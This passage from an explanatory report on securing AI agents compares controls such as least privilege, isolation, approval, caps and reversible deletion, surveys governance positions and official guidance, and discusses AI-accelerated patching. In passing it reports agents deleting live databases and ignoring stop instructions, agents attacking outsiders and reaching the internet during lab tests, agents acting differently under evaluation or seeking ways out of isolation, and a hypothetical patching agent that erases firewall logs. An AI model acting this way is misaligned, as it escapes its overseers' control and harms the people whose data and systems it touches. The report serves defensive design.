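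Under the stop requirement, someone still has to decide in advance what a safe state is, because halting an agent halfway through a database change might leave the data in worse condition than letting it finish. Perez adds that the law rarely specifies who may stop a system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Of the 40 AI governance instruments he examined from several countries, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping.

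Gardhouse and colleagues think the EU AI Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. Nannini and colleagues describe a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### Blame without power

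A legal duty of oversight could make things worse for supervisors if it makes them responsible for an agent without giving them the means to oversee it. Suppose a company requires an engineer to approve several hundred commands a day and judges her by how much work the agent finishes. When one of the commands deletes a database, the log records her approval, and the company can cite it as evidence of human oversight, although it gave her neither the time to read the commands nor a good reason to slow the agent down.

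According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), responsibility in such cases can be attributed only if the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. The engineer might meet neither requirement, while the manager who set her workload could have changed the arrangement. Understanding can easily be lost. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study accepted code without understanding all of it because the tests passed, and would still have been responsible for it in a real job.

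Supervisors should still sometimes be accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability and other factors, so people may check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. An engineer who had time to review a command, could see what it would delete and was free to refuse it would share the blame for approving it carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and that the person supervising an agent not benefit from approving its work.

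## Which controls still work when the operator changes

Every security control depends on an assumption about the operator. A training course helps only if the operator remembers it, and the threat of dismissal deters only someone with a job to lose. A company that hands a person's work to a program or an AI agent may keep the old controls without checking whether these assumptions still hold. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, finds the same problem in security software, which is mostly designed on the assumption that people start actions and machines carry them out predictably.

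The table gives the assumption behind ten common controls and how well it holds for each operator. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Control | Assumption | Person | Conventional program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The operator remembers the lesson | Partly; the effect is often small | Not applicable; a programmer changes the code | Partly; developers must retrain the model, or the agent must reread the lesson |
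| Sanctions | The operator has something to lose | Mostly, but they do little against accidents | Not at all | Not at all; they affect only the people responsible for it |
| Testing | The operator will behave the same way next time | Poorly | Well, under the same conditions | Partly; repeated tests give a failure rate |
| Least privilege | Someone knows beforehand what the task needs | Mostly | Well | Well for narrow tasks, poorly for open-ended ones |
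| Separation of duties | The two parties make different mistakes | Mostly, unless they collude or one defers to the other | Only if the two programs work differently | Poorly for two copies of one model, better if a person or fixed rule does the checking |
| Staged release | A fault shows up before the next stage | Partly; new staff can start with small jobs | Well for crashes, poorly for hidden defects | Partly; a small rise in errors is hard to see |
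| Rate and spending caps | Harm comes from many actions or large sums | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, but one permitted deletion can be enough |
| Isolation | No other way out exists | Partly; people can carry information out | Well, unless an attacker takes over the program | Partly; an agent may search for a way out |
| Approval | The reviewer can keep up and understands the request | Mostly | Well before release, poorly for single actions | Poorly for frequent requests, perhaps better for rare ones |
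| Delayed or reversible deletion | Someone notices in time, and the operator can't skip the delay | Well | Well | Well, if every way of deleting data has the delay |

A change of operator affects training and sanctions most, because they act on the operator, and delayed deletion least, because it acts on the command regardless of who or what sent it.

### Teaching and testing an agent

Unlike an employee, who remembers what went wrong before, an agent often starts each session with no memory of the last. The woman whose healthcare platform Ferris and Bonilla studied therefore kept a rulebook that her coding agent reread at the start of every session. Agents could propose new lessons, but she decided which to keep.

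Unlike people taking a training course, every new agent with a rulebook starts with all the lessons. But each lesson is still only text in the model's context, like Lemkin's warnings to the Replit agent. The platform's owner therefore turned some lessons into automated tests, which would catch an old fault if an agent reintroduced it.

Before trusting a passing test, she had the original fault recreated and confirmed that the test then failed. This was sensible, because some of her other checks had gone wrong without anyone noticing. One report's pass rate counted only the checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran didn't lower it.

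Testing the agent itself takes many runs. If an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be about 1%. To show that an agent breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 runs, a company would need about 30,000 clean runs.

An agent's test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a prompt can affect how a model performs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Testing can therefore show that an agent is too unreliable to use, but it can't replace a limit on what the agent can do.

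### An agent that clears a test database

Suppose a developer has an agent clear a test database whenever a test needs a clean start, about 20 times a day. The agent runs in the developer's terminal and has the developer's logins and a settings file listing the addresses of both the test and live databases. The developer then adds controls one at a time.

The developer first applies least privilege by giving the agent its own account that works only on the test database. If the agent picks the wrong address, the live database refuses the connection. This would have saved the personal website whose tables the Opus 5 agent emptied, and similar limits would have protected Resend and GitHub. It wouldn't have helped Replit's customer until someone had separated the test data from the live data. Setting up the account takes some work, and the agent can no longer compare the two databases to find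 differences in their structure.

The agent can still read the developer's files, and one of them may contain a more powerful credential, as happened at PocketOS. The developer therefore isolates the agent in a temporary container that holds only the project's files and can connect only to the test database. The system destroys the container after each run. CoSAI recommends temporary environments because an attacker who takes over an agent cannot remain in the environment after the task ends.

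In the container, the agent can't look up documentation or download software, so the developer has to supply whatever it needs. Connecting the container to an internal server that supplies software packages would be more convenient, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server of that kind.

The next control is reversible deletion. The database saves a copy of itself before each clearance and keeps it for 48 hours, and the agent's account can't delete these copies. Test data hardly needs this protection, but on the live database it would help with mistakes that nobody foresaw. Frequent, tested copies would have spared GitLab most of its losses. Copies don't protect against leaks, though, and they take up storage. A company that has to erase a customer's personal data must also erase it from the copies.

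A cap of five clearances an hour would stop an agent stuck in a loop. In a larger system, a cap of 50 deletions per run would have limited Atlassian's script to 50 sites instead of 883. The drawback is that engineers occasionally have to wait or ask someone to raise the cap. The agent shouldn't be able to raise it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

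The developer could also approve every clearance, but would have to review about 5,000 requests in a working year, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's testers were already less careful after 50. The approvals would prevent very little, since the agent can no longer reach live data.

A second person's approval is more useful when someone wants to widen the agent's access. The request could show the database's name, how many records it holds and the time of the newest one. If the newest record is two minutes old, the database is probably live. If Amazon had required a colleague's approval before Kiro changed a live system, someone might have questioned the plan to delete it.

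The developer also needs a way to stop the agent without sending it a message, which Summer Yue lacked when OpenClaw was deleting her email. A button that shuts down the container and cancels the agent's account would work even if the model ignored instructions. The button wouldn't prevent the first mistake, and someone has to test it regularly.

The developer could replace the agent's command line with a single function, written in ordinary code, that clears the database at a fixed address. The agent would then decide only when to call the function, so a button would work just as well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering simpler alternatives like this for repetitive tasks.

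A fixed function can still run against the wrong database. GitHub's test routine was also conventional software, and a wrong setting pointed it at the live database. The function should look for a marker that exists only in the test database, and stop if the marker is missing.

These limits barely hinder the agent because clearing a database is a narrow job. They would hinder it much more if the developer asked it to "fix whatever is slowing the site down", since it might need to inspect live traffic, change settings and restart services. People who agree about the test database can disagree sharply about a task like this, and they hold four broad positions.

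### Established principles are enough

One view is that organisations already know how to secure agents but often fail to do it. Least privilege, separate test and live systems, and tested backups would have prevented or limited most of the database losses described so far, whichever operator caused them. An agent is still software running on ordinary computers, so administrators can restrict its credentials and network connections. A new discipline of agent security might even do harm if it drew attention away from basic work, such as finding an old token in a forgotten file.

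The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners largely agree, and advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

Ferris and Bonilla offer modest support for this view. They compared the healthcare platform's checks, which had built up through incidents and reviews, with 84 items from established sources on software security and health privacy. The checks covered 69 of the items (82%), even though nobody had consulted those sources when creating the checks. The overlap suggests that building software with agents raises many familiar security concerns. But it doesn't show how many of the platform's actual failures someone could have predicted from the older lists, which would be the most important evidence for this view.

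The main objection is that least privilege is hard to enforce when an agent chooses its own steps. The six agencies concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

### Agents should be managed like employees

Companies have long relied on operators who are capable but make mistakes and can fall for a lie. A new payments clerk starts with small invoices, reports to a named manager and can't both add a supplier and pay it. The clerk gains authority as their record grows. Some companies monitor staff for signs of insider crime. Companies designed these practices for unpredictable operators, so they may suit AI agents better than controls designed for fixed programs.

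The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting agents with limited access, increasing their independence in steps, and reducing it after failures. They also suggest trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally.

The comparison between clerks and AI agents fails for practices that depend on the individual, such as sanctions and training. A clerk's five-year record helps predict how that clerk will behave tomorrow, but an agent's record may be much less useful once its developer replaces the model. A manager can also get to know a handful of clerks, but one person may be responsible for hundreds of agents that each act every few seconds.

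### Agents need limits while they run

Others argue that permissions set before a task begins are too crude for an AI agent that chooses its steps during the task. They want software to check each tool call as the agent makes it, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends.

A customer-support agent may need permission to open any customer's record, but no single enquiry requires it to open 10,000. An ordinary permission lets it open all 10,000 or none. A limit that counts the records the agent has already opened could stop it at 20.

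The review sets out seven requirements for authorising agents. The two main gaps it identifies are enforcement at run time and limits on what an agent can accumulate through many permitted actions. Checking every combination in advance is becoming less realistic as the number of tools grows. One study the review cites found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share took actions instead of only reading information.

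Defenders of established principles can reply that none of this is new, since the market access rule has required brokers to check orders automatically since long before AI agents. According to the review, its individual principles are well established, but existing mechanisms don't cover the combination of problems that agents create.

A program can easily count records, but a rule such as "open only the records this enquiry needs" is harder to enforce because it requires judging what an action is for. CoSAI says there is no reliable way to work out the intent behind a request in ordinary language and allow or refuse the request on that basis. A second model could judge the intent, but an attacker might deceive that model too.

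Parisel's test for least autonomy examines permissions before deployment. It can't stop an agent that is already running, but it can show which groups of agents most need run-time checks or a person's approval.

### Companies should not deploy fully autonomous agents

The most restrictive position is that no agent should take consequential actions unless a person can stop it first. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all employ specialists in the risks of advanced AI, yet agents still attacked outsiders during their tests. Most companies have less expertise and are unlikely to do better. The attacked organisations had no say in whether the agents were run.

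Testing can't remove this risk, partly because most companies that deploy agents can't afford thorough tests of long tasks, according to Mitchell and colleagues. They supply much of the argument for this position, although they recommend better support for the people who supervise agents.

Companies could keep many of the benefits of agents under such a rule. CoSAI describes a composite example, based on real companies' practices, in which a system fails at 2 a.m. Agents gather the logs, look for the cause and write a fix. When an engineer picks up the phone ten minutes later, the fix is ready for review. CoSAI recommends having agents write such changes but leaving deployment to people and a fixed release process.

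The rule still relies on human approval, and there is good evidence that people approve too much. CoSAI itself doubts how carefully a tired engineer reads a proposed change at 2 a.m., particularly if the agents wrote the only account of the incident. "Fully autonomous" is also a poor measure of danger, because a fully autonomous agent that labels holiday photographs can do less harm than one that asks a careless user to approve each payment.

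### Where they really disagree

All four positions would keep the live password away from the agent that clears the test database. They differ over the request to fix a slow website:

- **Established principles.** The agent works on a copy of the site and proposes changes.
- **Agents as employees.** The agent gets a junior engineer's access to the live site, and more after some months of good work.
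- **Run-time limits.** The agent works on the live site, but software blocks deletions and allows only one restart an hour.
- **No full autonomy.** The agent diagnoses the problem, and a person approves each change to the live site.

People disagree about whether anyone can set narrow enough permissions before the work starts. Investigators could test this by asking careful administrators, who don't know the outcomes, what access they would have given each agent in a large set of incidents. If that access would still have allowed most of the harmful actions, the case for run-time limits would be much stronger.

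People also disagree about whether an agent's good record predicts its future behaviour. Companies could test this by comparing the same agent's error rates before and after each change of model. If the rates usually stayed the same, increasing an agent's authority over time would make more sense.

The remaining question is how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on other people, and evidence can't settle it. A company that keeps the profits may accept a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster, while a stranger whose records would be exposed may not. This is the best argument for requiring consent before irreversible actions, even if the other controls usually work.

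Established security principles have the strongest support in the documented database losses, because they would have worked without anyone predicting what the agent would do. They protect less when the dangerous action is part of the agent's job, such as paying suppliers, and run-time limits are more useful in those cases. Treating an agent like an employee helps a company decide who is responsible for it, but is a poor guide to changing its behaviour.

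### Official guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate, the US cyber security agency CISA and other partners published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It has no legal force. It draws on all four positions, combining existing security frameworks, gradual increases in autonomy, and a check of identity and permission at every request.

It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until standards mature, organisations should prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

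Practice had already departed from this advice, since the same document reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance also suggests that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, but their agreement may add little assurance if they run on the same model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its existing security controls to AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported in August 2025 that NIST had proposed a series of "overlays", which adjust standard controls for a particular use. The proposal covered single agents and systems of several agents. NIST was still asking for comments, so the overlays were not yet final.

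OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes voluntary lists of common risks, including a 2026 top ten for agentic applications. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include that top ten in their further reading. They warn that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's 2025 list for language models concentrate on the weaknesses of models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

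Australia's industry department also funded the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, though the report doesn't commit the government to any action. The report sorts systems by who governs the agents in them. One company may control them all, several companies may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A company can limit its own agent's spending in any of these settings. When that agent deals with strangers' agents, which the company can't test or restrict, more of the company's protection has to come from shared rules and public infrastructure.

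### Fast patches and slow changes

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update but delays security patches for some machines. During the delay, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs. AI has made this trade-off more urgent by finding flaws faster.

In October 2026, the conflict affected much of the web. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. A 2024 security audit had found signs of one flaw. PHP's developers worried that a fix would break existing sites, create new ways to overload them, or force changes to many add-ons. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

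AI tools changed that assessment. After companies used them to review PHP's code, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws on 11 August, and the PHP security team made fixing them its top priority. The team planned to release the patches once PHP's distributors were ready, but brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, after rumours spread and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack.

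Krebs (2026) wrote in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70% of websites needed the update and that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Governments and companies around the world took sites offline, as Scribner (2026) also reported in *Black October*. They accepted a definite loss of availability to avoid the risk of an attacker taking control.

Many sites couldn't simply install the patch. An analysis quoted by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 (about 15%) used versions that no longer receive updates. Cloudflare offered partial protection by blocking traffic that looked like an attack. Such a filter works quickly and doesn't change the site's code, but it may miss an attack in an unfamiliar form.

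The following month brought a series of failures that seemed to show the opposite danger. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press, listed these among others:

| Date in November 2026 | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft's email and workplace services | A failed server upgrade, linked to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
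| 13 | A US aviation network, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase's payments | A software bug |
| 17 | Several Apple services | An internal update |
| 17 | A classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The US government, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft added that its outage didn't stem from AI or agents. The NSA outage has the clearest connection with AI-found flaws. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, said that some systems there did "not come back up" after patching that followed the PHP alert, but the NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. The outages are therefore weak evidence that a rush to patch is causing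 failures generally.

Microsoft's case also shows a limit of slow change. The company began deploying the network fix in the summer, but the defect still caused an outage in November.

A company can compare the two risks with a simple calculation. Suppose that a test period of T days would reveal any fault in a patch. Testing first is worthwhile if

q × F > a × T × B

where q is the chance that the patch is faulty, F is the cost of a faulty patch per machine, a is the daily chance that an attacker breaks into an unpatched machine, and B is the cost of a break-in.

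If a patch has a 1% chance of a fault that would cost $10,000 per machine, testing it saves an average of $100 per machine. If a break-in costs $100,000 and has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each day, a three-day test adds an expected loss of $3, so the company should test first. If attackers are actively using the flaw and the daily chance is 1%, the same test adds about $3,000, so the company should patch at once. A one-hour test would add about $42, so it is worthwhile even during an attack.

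These figures are invented, but they suggest that much of the conflict is about how long each stage lasts. Running the update on a few machines for an hour would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed computers almost immediately, but the same test wouldn't have exposed Microsoft's fault.

US policy follows similar reasoning. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer less serious ones. According to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, civilian agencies must fix certain flaws within three days, and the threat from AI was one reason for the order. Officials consider whether the flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to use it, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they gain. The first three affect the chance of a break-in, and the last affects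 the damage it does. Three days is a demanding deadline, since the organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to use.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2026 that AI would lead to a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The agency advises organisations to install updates by default, and automatically where possible, according to National Technology's *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. It also recommends hot patching, which repairs a program without restarting it. It advises organisations that can't patch everything to start with the systems at the edge of their networks and with critical security infrastructure.

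Microsoft likewise expects each of its security releases to contain more fixes, and says it is investing in testing so that quality doesn't drop as updates come faster. That testing matters more when updates install automatically, because customers have less chance to catch a fault themselves.

Other controls can give a company more time to test patches. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, says that effective security controls remain the best defence as new flaws come to light. In the calculation above, if isolation and least privilege halve the cost of a break-in, a company can justify testing a patch for twice as long.

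Companies may also ask agents to install patches, which brings the agent's own weaknesses into the process. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. In another example, a patching agent can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. A safer patching agent could install only updates that the supplier had digitally signed, on a few machines at a time, and would have no access to the logs.
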